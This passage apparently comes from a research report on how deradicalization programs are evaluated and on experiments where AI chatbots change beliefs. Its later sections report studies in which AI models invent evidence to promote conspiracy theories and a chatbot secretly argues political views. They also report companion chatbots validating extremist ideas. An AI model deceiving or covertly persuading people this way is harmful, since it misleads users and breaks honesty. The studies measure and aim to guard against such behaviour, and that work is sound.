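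The Belgian figure isn't strictly a base rate either, because the records don't show who had counseling. If counseling prevented many offenses, the rate without it would be higher. Finding out whether it did would require data on people who didn't go through a program.

The Unity Initiative, a British organization, claims to have reintegrated more than 50 released terrorist prisoners with no reoffending, according to Maiberg (2025), in *Evidence or Instinct?* At the Belgian rate, each person has a 97.5 percent chance of avoiding a new terrorism conviction, so the chance that all 50 would avoid one is 0.975^50, or about 28 percent. The organization may do excellent work, but this record would not be surprising even if its work had no effect.

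Maiberg also objects that reoffending is just one part of a larger process. A man can keep all his old beliefs and stay out of court, and Vande Velde and Mine acknowledge that reconviction reveals nothing about deradicalization. Counting reoffenders also gives the same weight to someone who rejoins a banned group as to someone who kills, so a program could halve the number of people who return to terrorism and still fail to stop the few who do the most harm.

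### How many people a fair test would need

To learn whether a program reduces reoffending, evaluators need to compare its participants with similar people who did not take part. Suppose 2.5 percent of people reoffend without the program and 1.25 percent reoffend with it. By convention, researchers want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size if it is real, which they call 80 percent power. They also want no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect if there is none. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

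n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reoffending rates, and 7.85 comes from the standards for power and false alarms. The calculation 7.85 × (0.0244 + 0.0123) / 0.000156 gives about 1,840 people in each group. The evaluators would expect about 46 reoffenders in the group without the program and 23 in the group with it.

The two groups together would need nearly 3,700 people. Hasisi, Carmel and colleagues (2019), in *Crime and Terror*, counted 4,235 terrorism convictions across the European Union in Europol's annual reports from 2007 to 2018, so the trial would have to enroll most of the people convicted over those years. At the end of 2021, prisons in England and Wales held only 229 people with terrorist or terrorist-connected convictions. If a trial split them evenly, the expected number of reoffenders would be about three in one group and one or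 two in the other, so one more arrest could reverse the result.

The number needed depends heavily on how common reoffending is. Each row below assumes that the program cuts the rate in half.

| Reoffend without the program | Reoffend with the program | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 30% | 40 |
| **10%** | 5% | 430 |
| **2.5%** | 1.25% | 1,840 |
| **0.01%** | 0.005% | 471,000 |

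The last row assumes that 1 in 10,000 people turn violent, as in the earlier example of screening a million people. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit 942,000 of them, but it would then have to spend several years finding out which of them had hurt someone. Asking them at the end of the conversation whether they had changed their minds is much easier, so developers are likely to do that instead, even though it measures reported changes in belief rather than violence.

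### Why Israeli rates are so much higher

Some studies find high rates of reimprisonment. Hasisi and colleagues used prison service data on 1,557 men from Jerusalem whom Israel had imprisoned as security offenders between 2004 and 2017. Of these men, 21 percent were back in prison for another security offense within a year of release, and 60 percent within five years. The five-year rate for ordinary criminals in Israel was 41 percent.

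The Jerusalem prisoners differed greatly from the Belgian offenders. Israel's category of security prisoner covers any illegal activity related to nationalist ideology. Forty-four percent of the prison terms for security offenses involved public disorder, such as throwing stones or blocking roads. Half of the first-time prisoners served 32 weeks or less, and half were under 20 when they got out. They also went home to an ongoing conflict. Among first-time prisoners, those affiliated with Fatah or Hamas returned to prison at about four times the rate of those with no affiliation.

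Even within Israel, the reoffending rate depends on whom researchers count. Hasisi and colleagues cite another study, which found that only 7.9 percent of security offenders released in 2008 returned to prison for a security offense within five years. A program's reoffending rate therefore has to be compared with the usual rate for the people it serves. A rate of 40 percent might be a very good result for a program in Jerusalem, while a rate of 5 percent might mean that a program in Belgium is making people worse.

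Programs are easier to test where reoffending is common. Hasisi and colleagues describe an evaluation of a German prison program for young right-wing offenders, in which 13.3 percent of participants reoffended, compared with 41.5 percent of those who did not receive the training. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance unless the groups were very small. But if participants already wanted to change, some of the gap would have appeared without the training.

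### Saudi Arabia's 100 percent

The Saudi program once claimed that all its graduates had stayed away from terrorism. Hasisi and colleagues report later estimates that 10 to 20 percent had returned to it, and some graduates have appeared on the kingdom's list of most-wanted terrorists. The claim could have been accurate in the first months after release, but clearly not later.

Even the later estimates are weak evidence of the counseling's effect. The program releases only prisoners who renounce their radical ideas, about half of its terrorism inmates, and keeps those it considers most dangerous. This selection alone can produce a low recidivism rate. If half of 100 prisoners had a 10 percent chance of returning to terrorism and the other half had a 50 percent chance, about 30 would return if the government released them all. If the government could tell the two groups apart and released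 only the safer one, the recidivism rate would be 10 percent even with no counseling.

Identifying the safer prisoners would be valuable, but the credit would belong to the people who assess them. The clerics could take credit only if their sessions had made dangerous prisoners safer. Graduates also face surveillance and pressure on their families, so some may avoid reoffending without having changed their minds.

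The same problems make it pointless to rank countries by their published rates. Hasisi and colleagues list 4.2 percent for a Dutch program, 48 percent for a Moroccan one, and more than 50 percent for the Yemeni debates. The Moroccan figure came from a prison official, and the Yemeni one was an estimate. These countries had different militants, different rules for release, and different police forces looking for reoffenders. A country that finds more of its reoffenders also appears to have a worse program.

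### The surveys of former Tamil Tigers

Sri Lanka's army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force known for its suicide bombings, in 2009. The government then sent about 12,000 people to rehabilitation centers. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2017), by the psychologists David Webber, Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues, surveyed former members. Unusually for this field, it compared people who had been through a program with others who had received much less of it or none.

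The researchers compared detainees who went through the full program, which included education, job training, sports, counseling and spiritual activities, with detainees who got only a minimal version. They also compared former members who had finished the program and gone home with Tamils in the community who had never belonged to the group. They used questionnaires to measure people's sense that their lives mattered and their extremism, including support for armed struggle.

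Extremism fell more among the detainees in the full program, and those who had gone home expressed less of it than other Tamils. Participants also reported a greater sense of personal significance and more goodwill toward the government. Arie Kruglanski, one of the study's authors, has a theory that people give up violence when they find another way to matter, and the results fit it. Bélanger later recommended the program as one of the world's best blueprints for deradicalization.

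*Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program* objects that staff from the centers were present while detainees answered the questions. Detainees had no access to lawyers and no clear criteria for release, and some families paid bribes to get relatives out. Detainees could reasonably have feared that honest answers about armed struggle would keep them there longer.

According to the critique, UN investigators identified eight rehabilitation centers where detainees had suffered abuses such as torture and sexual violence. They concluded that sexual violence was part of an institutional policy within the security forces. Webber and colleagues mentioned only that some analysts doubted that life in the centers was as comfortable as the authorities suggested. Their paper calls the research team unaffiliated with the government, but other publications describe one author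 as an adviser to the rehabilitation program and another as having led it.

If staff were present when both groups of detainees answered, fear alone would not explain why the full program's participants became more moderate than the others. But those participants had also had more practice giving the answers staff wanted. Assignment to the groups was not random, so they may have differed in other ways as well.

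The comparison with other Tamils is weaker. Many former detainees had to report to the authorities regularly and received unannounced visits at home, which gave them more reason than their neighbors to sound moderate. Many may also never have been extremists. Officials in the internment camps told people to declare themselves if they had spent "even a day" with the Tigers, and the Tigers had forced some of these people to join. The government considered only 1,351 detainees to have been leaders or heavily involved. Even before rehabilitation, people who had been forced to join might well have liked the Tigers less than the average Tamil did.

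The study is therefore good evidence that people who had been through the program gave more moderate answers, but poor evidence that the program changed their beliefs. The critics campaign against the program, but their main point about measurement doesn't depend on their politics. Anonymous questionnaires that officials couldn't see would have been much more convincing, provided that the detainees believed their answers were protected in this way.

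### Before and after the Healthy Identity Intervention

When reoffending is too rare to count, evaluators can look for changes that should come before it. Keane and colleagues did this for the Healthy Identity Intervention, which works on participants' identity more than on doctrine. They studied 65 men and five women who completed it in England and Wales between 2012 and 2019, 45 percent of everyone who had completed it. They compared three sets of ratings, using records from the six months before the program, the program itself and the six months after.

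| Measure | What it is based on | Change after the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Extremism Risk Guidance** | Trained assessors' judgment of engagement with extremism, intent and capability | Engagement and intent fell |
| **Extremism Behavioural Indicator** | 43 signs of involvement or disengagement that researchers looked for in case records | Intent and skills improved, but disillusionment and identity showed no significant change |
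| **Offender Assessment System** | Standard scores that predict ordinary reoffending | No significant change |

Scores on the last measure depend heavily on facts that no course can alter, such as a person's age at sentencing and number of previous convictions, so the lack of change there is not very discouraging. The lack of change in disillusionment and identity is more serious because the program is supposed to affect both. But with only 70 people, the evaluation could have missed a modest improvement.

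The prison service's staff gave a more favorable account. Keane and colleagues also analyzed 30 end-of-program reports by facilitators, and 29 recorded progress, including repeated signs of disillusionment. Facilitators may have noticed doubts that never reached the case records, but they also had an incentive to see them because they had spent months trying to produce them.

Keane and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation had no control group and that its findings are only "indicative". Some participants had shown signs of leaving extremism before their first assessment, and people often change with time anyway. Many participants had also taken courses about ideology, which could explain some of the improvement. The sample excluded people who dropped out or had incomplete records, and the assessors presumably knew who had finished the program. The researchers worked for the prison service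 and designed the second measure themselves, though four people coded the records and their coding generally matched when checked.

The researchers doubted that a control group was possible, since so many terrorism offenders are eligible for the program. A waiting list might provide one if more people volunteer than facilitators can take at once. Staff could choose by lottery who starts first, and assessors who don't know the order could rate everyone after six months. Those still waiting would show how much people change without the program. The comparison would show whether the program produces the changes it is meant to produce, but not whether it prevents attacks.

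### What auditors could say about Prevent

The Home Office says in its factsheet that Prevent has supported more than 6,000 people away from violent ideologies since 2015. This figure counts the people who received help, without showing how many of them held those ideologies in the first place or would have moved away from them anyway.

The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, examined Prevent's early intervention work in November 2026. It found evidence that the program "has a positive impact on those who receive support" and praised the cooperation among the agencies on Channel panels. But it considered proving that Prevent reduces terrorism inherently difficult, so it could not reach its usual kind of conclusion on value for money. It also noted that Prevent costs little compared with an attack.

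The National Audit Office found evidence of benefits to the people supported, so Prevent Watch (2026) went too far when it headed its response "National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective". But according to the group, the audit also found that the Home Office had done only limited work to evaluate Channel, had no transparent research strategy and had delayed some of its own studies. The difficulty of the subject does not excuse this failure. *The response to the Independent Review of Prevent* records that the government had promised "a full evaluation of Channel" in its reply to William Shawcross's 2023 review.

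Evaluators would need an enormous number of participants to show that Channel prevents attacks, because so few of the people referred would ever have attacked anyone. GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* cites an independent commission's finding that more than 90 percent of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 raised no counterterrorism concerns. Evaluators would need far fewer participants to test whether a mentor helps a teenager get back to school or makes him less drawn to violence. Channel adopted 1,472 cases in a single year, so the Home Office has enough participants for such a study.

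The comparison with the cost of an attack is also weaker than it sounds. Prevent would be worth its cost if it stopped even one large attack, but that is true of any inexpensive program, whether or not it actually stops attacks. The benefits to the people Channel supports are a better reason to keep it, but they would justify it more as social work than as counterterrorism.

### Seventeen usable studies

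Most programs have less evidence behind them than this. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covered programs for people already involved in violent extremism. Its searches found 11,836 studies published up to 2019, but only 17 contained a sufficiently sound evaluation based on original data. In those 17, attempts to change beliefs were harder to carry out, and on average less effective, than attempts to help people disengage and return to society. Researchers reported success less often for religious education and online challenges to extremist ideas than for practical and social help. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 largely supported these conclusions.

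This is the best summary available, and it fits Silke's suspicion that practical help matters more than debate. But the researchers summarized the studies in words rather than combining their results into one estimate, and they warn that serious flaws in the studies limit confidence in the conclusions. The 17 studies include an early report on the Sri Lankan program and the trials in which former extremists wrote to strangers on Facebook. If detainees in Sri Lanka told researchers what the staff wanted to hear, the review's evidence has the same flaw.

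Job training and courses on doctrine may also face different standards. A job training course may count as a success if participants finish it and find work, which is easy to check. A course on doctrine has to show that people changed their minds, which is harder to achieve and observe. The different standards could explain part of the gap in measured success, even if beliefs are no harder to change than behavior. A fair comparison would judge both by the same outcome, such as whether participants had gone back to their old group two years later.

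McBride, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Terrorist and Extremist Reintegration Programming*, used a different search method and also found few evaluations. Of the 2,464 articles they screened, 271 were on programs for terrorists and extremists, but only 37 dealt directly with evaluation, and some of those discussed how to evaluate programs without evaluating one. They cite three obstacles that Horgan and Braddock identified in 2010: few programs clearly define success, outsiders cannot check the data, and nobody has tried to evaluate the programs systematically.

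Program staff have reasons for not measuring results. Maiberg interviewed 12 practitioners from Europe and North America and found that half used standard tools or set criteria to track clients' progress. Others relied on professional intuition or distrusted the tools. Some were reluctant to promise results because they could lose funding or credibility if one client relapsed. This fear is understandable, since one attack gets more public attention than many people quietly leaving extremism. But it discourages staff from keeping records that could show how a single failure compares with the program's other results.

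Programs that evaluate themselves tend to report flattering results. The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’* reports that in 2018 a study commissioned by the Home Office found only two of 33 government-funded programs in Britain, run in places such as schools, youth centers and sports clubs, to be effective. Many of the 33 had previously claimed success rates of more than 90 percent based on their own evaluations, according to The Week, citing the *Daily Express*.

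Simple figures on behavior can mislead too. Maiberg describes a Norwegian project for young skinheads whose staff counted members of the local group. The number fell from 68 to 15 over three years. Because most of the participants were minors and their parents were involved, the staff could be fairly sure who had left. But teenagers often drift out of groups as they grow up, and there was no similar town without the project for comparison. Denmark's count of people traveling to Syria and Iraq also fell, but Islamic State was losing its territory at the time, so people had much less reason to go.

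### When release depends on the answer

Asking people what they believe reveals little when their release depends on the answer. Xinjiang's centers, where officials used scores for "ideological transformation" to help decide when people could leave, are the extreme case. A center can claim near-total success, as those officials did, while changing few minds. Suppose it holds 1,000 people, 300 of whom never held the forbidden beliefs. Of the other 700, 70 change their minds, and nine in ten of the remaining 630 pretend to. Then 937 people would disavow the forbidden beliefs, though only 70 had changed their minds.

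| | Profess the approved view | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never held the forbidden beliefs** | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| **Changed their minds** | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| **Still hold the forbidden beliefs** | 567 | 63 | 630 |
| **Total** | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |

The center can report a transformation rate of 94 percent, although it has changed the beliefs of only 7 percent of its detainees. If it had persuaded nobody, nine in ten of the 700 detainees with forbidden beliefs would still have pretended to change, and the rate would have been 93 percent. The official rate depends mostly on how many detainees were willing to lie to go home and how many had no forbidden beliefs to begin with, and hardly at all on whether the lessons worked.

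Harsher treatment would raise the rate further. If the center frightened the last 63 people into professing the approved view, it would reach 100 percent without persuading anyone else. Officials who judge a center by its transformation rate therefore reward it for frightening people.

The example leaves out the staff's judgment, and an experienced teacher may see through a detainee who recites the lesson too smoothly. But in Xinjiang the officials who ran the lessons also assigned the scores, and a high failure rate would have made them look bad. Detainees could also learn which performances convinced the staff by noticing who was released.

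Milder incentives have the same effect to a lesser degree. What people say they believe is better evidence when the reward is small, but evaluators cannot tell from the answers alone how many people pretended in order to get it.

To get honest answers, an evaluator has to remove the reward for dishonest ones. The evaluator could work independently of the program, interview people after their release, and promise that no official will see their answers. One way to protect people who do not trust that promise is to have everyone privately flip a coin before hearing the question "Do you still support armed struggle?" Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a yes does not incriminate anyone. If 240 of 400 people say yes, about 200 of them did so because of the coin. The other 40 or so are about 20 percent of the 200 who answered truthfully,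 which suggests that about 20 percent of the group still supports armed struggle.

This method gives only an estimate for the group, which is enough to judge a program but doesn't help an official decide whether one particular man can go home. The official has to rely more on behavior that is harder to fake, such as whether the man has cut off his old comrades even when he could contact them. Even then, a prisoner who knows what the official is looking for can fake it for a while.

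Surveillance after release, as in Xinjiang and Sri Lanka, can also distort people's answers. As long as they think they could be sent back for the wrong opinion, a survey taken at home has much the same problem as one taken in the camp.

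## AI systems that try to correct beliefs

People who take part in online experiments on AI persuasion have little reason to lie about what they believe, because they are free to leave whatever they answer. Researchers can also randomly assign hundreds of them to a chatbot that argues against their views or to one that chats about something else. Hardly any program for extremists has used random assignment. The evidence that AI can change beliefs is therefore much better than the evidence for human programs, but it comes from different people and mostly concerns different beliefs.

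### How a correcting dialogue works

The usual method comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants describe a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence that persuaded them. A language model condenses each description into one sentence, and participants rate their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

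The researchers then gave his explanation and rating to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to persuade him that the theory was wrong. If he wrote that the moon landings must be fake because the flag seems to wave, the model could explain that a flag keeps swinging after an astronaut twists the pole, and then answer whatever he raised next. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, he rated the same sentence again. The researchers also asked participants in the first experiment to rate it again ten days and two months later.

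A comparison group followed the same procedure, but instead of arguing about the theory, its members talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The researchers needed this group to separate the effect of the argument from the tendency of extreme answers to drift toward the middle when people answer twice.

The two main experiments included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, confidence in the theory fell 16.8 points more among those who argued with the AI than in the comparison group. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who argued with the AI ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the comparison group. Nearly three-quarters of those who argued with the AI still rated their theory at 50 or higher.

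The change in belief lasted, and ratings did not shift significantly over the following two months. The effect would still be substantial even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and their belief in it did not fall significantly.

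### What makes the dialogue work

In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, changed the dialogue one feature at a time. They began with 1,290 believers, whose average confidence was about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **Original, with evidence and argument** | 10.9 points |
| **AI told to inform rather than persuade** | 11.6 points |
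| **AI told to keep its answers short** | 13.8 points |
| **Conversation presented as a debate** | 11.9 points |
| **Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds** | 9.1 points |
| **AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument** | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the original. In that version, the AI told more stories and more often asked participants to think about the harm their belief might do. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single tailored message without a conversation lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full dialogue and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on building rapport or wearing someone down.

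Prison counselors often have to win a prisoner's trust first, but a survey participant has little reason to suspect the chatbot of spying. Still, across three experiments combined, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, though belief also fell by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust.

The result on disclosure suggests that an operator loses little persuasive effect by being open about its aim. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect, so it could have missed a moderate loss. Because everyone in it had already agreed to take part, it also can't show how many people would decline to talk to a chatbot that announced its purpose.

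### Prejudice, breaking news and political opinions

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on beliefs more closely tied to extremism. Their *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* covers 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another talked with it about working from home, and a third read a notice that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no reasons given.

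The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the notice. The notice is a useful comparison because participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have responded to it too. About half of the original effect remained a month later.

Changing people's attitudes toward Jews proved harder, and participants' average view of Jews did not improve significantly. Among the 266 who began with an unfavorable view, favorability rose 7.3 points more after the dialogue than after the unrelated chat, but a simple comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference. The dialogue also lowered belief in the antisemitic theories less among the quarter of participants who believed them most strongly. The Anti-Defamation League supported the research and hopes to reduce antisemitism, but its report includes these less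 favorable results (ADL, 2025).

The method seems to work less well while the facts are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. They included Democrats who thought the attack was fake and Republicans who thought it was an inside job. A conversation with the AI reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. That is between a third and a half of the effect in the 2024 experiments, possibly because the AI had less settled evidence to offer.

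Other researchers have used chatbots to moderate political opinions. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots oppose the most polarized views of 1,035 people, whose positions became less polarized. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also found that chatbots reduced polarization and that the effects persisted after a month, but the chatbots were about as effective as paid humans or a fixed text. In one of Walter's experiments, a chatbot made Americans' views on support for Ukraine more moderate. A moderate view on that question is not necessarily more accurate, so this differs from correcting a belief by replacing a falsehood with a fact.

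### Instilling false beliefs

The 2024 experiments did not establish whether the AI succeeded because it was right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

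| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards removed** | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| **Standard** | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| **Told to use only accurate arguments** | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When it wasn't instructed to be accurate, the AI instilled false beliefs about as well as it removed them. One participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behavior, after a conversation full of invented evidence. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

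Instructing the AI to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at persuading people of falsehoods, but left it nearly as effective at debunking them. In about one in seven conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. In other conversations, it still misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately could miss this kind of deception.

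In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied when told to promote a theory, and they raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such an instruction.

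The false persuasion could also be reversed. Right after the experiment, a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The man who had been 99 percent sure about the chemicals dropped to 10 percent. Outside an experiment, though, someone would have to know that a person had been misled and send them the correction.

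These results weaken any argument that an AI's view is shown to be correct when it changes people's minds. They also make the operator's instructions very important, because people cannot reliably tell which kind of AI they are talking to.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared how well AI chatbots and skilled people change minds in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

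The human persuaders had strong incentives. The researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, 5.6 more than the tournament's top performers and 8.2 more than ordinary online workers. It also beat 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

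The debaters then practiced against the AI and reviewed what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. They still lost, by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI's speed let it supply more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. When more of their partner's claims were inaccurate, participants were barely more likely to think the partner had made things up.

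In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to a small, real decision. But the experiments tested only typed messages between strangers, which suit a language model and exclude much of what an exit coach does.

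Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the effect had hardly changed after two months. People may encounter new arguments about policy more often than about the moon landings, but the follow-up times also differed, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

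### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, someone asked the participants to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips arguments into ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

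The first group used the ordinary chatbot. The second used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and ended with one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

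One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw it raised, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention contains far less information than a whole conversation.

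The timing favored the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. But even among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to argue covertly in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open conversation's. The 21-point shift might also have shrunk over several months, as the effects on British policy opinions did.

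Users partly noticed the covert persuasion, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The experiment suggests that covert persuasion, the approach closest to manipulation, is much less effective than open argument. The effects could be larger if a company trained its model specifically to persuade or pushed one political outlook across many subjects. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions restrained and tested only one policy, on which many Americans have no firm opinion.

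### Chatbots already in use or in development

The researchers behind the conspiracy experiments have put a debunking chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* quotes Costello as saying that AI may have an advantage when a conversation turns into an argument because it is "tireless". Like callers to an exit hotline, visitors have to seek out the site, though many of them may be curious rather than doubting their beliefs.

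ThroughLine is planning a tool that would intervene when users show violent extremist tendencies, whether or not they have sought help. The firm is discussing the project with the Christchurch Call, which would provide guidance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Companies Gear To Tackle Extremism With An Intervention Tool* describes an approach that engages people, assesses their needs and refers them to help instead of relying on bans. A ban can leave a dangerous person without help and unknown to the authorities. In February 2026, according to Reuters, the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had banned the future perpetrator of a deadly school shooting without telling the authorities.

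The tool was at an early stage in April 2026. OECD's *New Zealand Develops AI Tool to Redirect Extremist Users to Deradicalization Support* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists it as still in testing. Elliot Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, told Reuters only that it was "something that we'd like to move toward". No results show whether people would accept the referral or whether the chatbot would change their beliefs.

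France already has a small referral chatbot, run by the Centre for Action and Prevention against the Radicalisation of Individuals (CAPRI). CAPRI began in 2015 as a service for families who feared that a relative was radicalizing. Its chatbot draws on anonymized past requests, research and official guides, and can direct people to psychologists and other specialists. Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, reports that about 50 people use it each month and that about 20 percent of them, or roughly ten people, genuinely need help. Because the chatbot mostly informs and refers people, even a large number of satisfied users would not show that AI can deradicalize anyone.

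Aldous, a chatbot made by Mythos Labs, is a closer counterpart to counseling. In 2025, rehabilitation programs in Indonesia and the Philippines used it with 52 former members of Islamic State and two Southeast Asian militant groups. Participants could talk to it on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger about what had led them into extremism. Staff told them that program administrators would see everything they wrote, and 80 percent still chose to talk to it.

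According to the company's own figures, 61 percent had a lower risk level after three months and none had a higher one. Champion warns that such evaluations tend to be small, short and hard for outsiders to check. Some of the former militants may also have written what they thought the administrators wanted to see. Aldous also produces risk assessments, and if the company based its figures on them, the same system counseled people and graded the results. The experience does show that some former militants will talk to a chatbot, which a survey of ordinary Americans could not show.

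### How ordinary chatbots respond to extremist views

Most people who raise extremist ideas with an AI will do so with a chatbot they already use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the think tank behind the Facebook messaging trials, tested ten chatbots in 2026. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) analyzed about 1,800 responses to prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The prompts imitated someone first encountering extremist ideas, someone who already believed them and someone moving toward harmful action.

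The results varied greatly by chatbot. Arya, from Gab, a platform popular with the far right, gave high-risk responses to 162 of 180 prompts, compared with about one in 30 responses from mainstream systems. AI companions, designed for emotional conversation, did worse than general-purpose chatbots, often because they validated what the user said. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down while recognizing signs of radicalization.

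On a five-point scale, the average risk of mainstream responses rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Responses did not become meaningfully more cautious as the prompts moved closer to violence. The most common problem in the riskier responses was agreement with a conspiracy theory, rather than direct encouragement of violence. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a commentary on the study, points out that a chatbot can discourage violence while leaving intact the conspiracy theory that makes violence seem reasonable.

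The researchers wrote the prompts and judged the replies themselves, so the study shows how the systems answered but not how the answers would have affected a real user's beliefs. A sympathetic reply might keep an angry man talking long enough to accept help, even if it scored worse than a blunt rebuttal that might drive him away. Dukić and colleagues recommend that companies build ways to calm users down and refer them to help before a threat is imminent. They also want prevention specialists to help develop these systems and independent researchers to evaluate them.

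### Paid volunteers and committed extremists

The people in the persuasion experiments agreed to discuss their beliefs before anyone tried to change them. They signed up for paid studies, passed attention checks and wrote out their reasons. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested people who take part in conspiracy-related groups or events. They also doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

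The difficulty of getting people to talk may limit a chatbot's effect more than their resistance to argument does. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's larger Facebook trial, 13.4 percent of the people contacted exchanged at least five messages. If a chatbot contacted 1,000 similar people and started conversations at the same rate, about 134 would talk to it. In the conspiracy experiments, between 17 and 27 percent of believers who had the full dialogue moved from thinking their theory probably true to thinking it probably false. At those rates, about 22 to 37 of the 1,000 would change their minds this way. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that they would be as open to evidence as the experiments' volunteers.

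Some results suggest that more committed people are harder to persuade. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by about 6 points among participants who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview, much less than the average drop. The 2026 replication found no significant difference of this kind, and belief still fell by about 7 points among people whose friends and family largely shared the belief. These results suggest that evidence can still weaken the beliefs of committed people.

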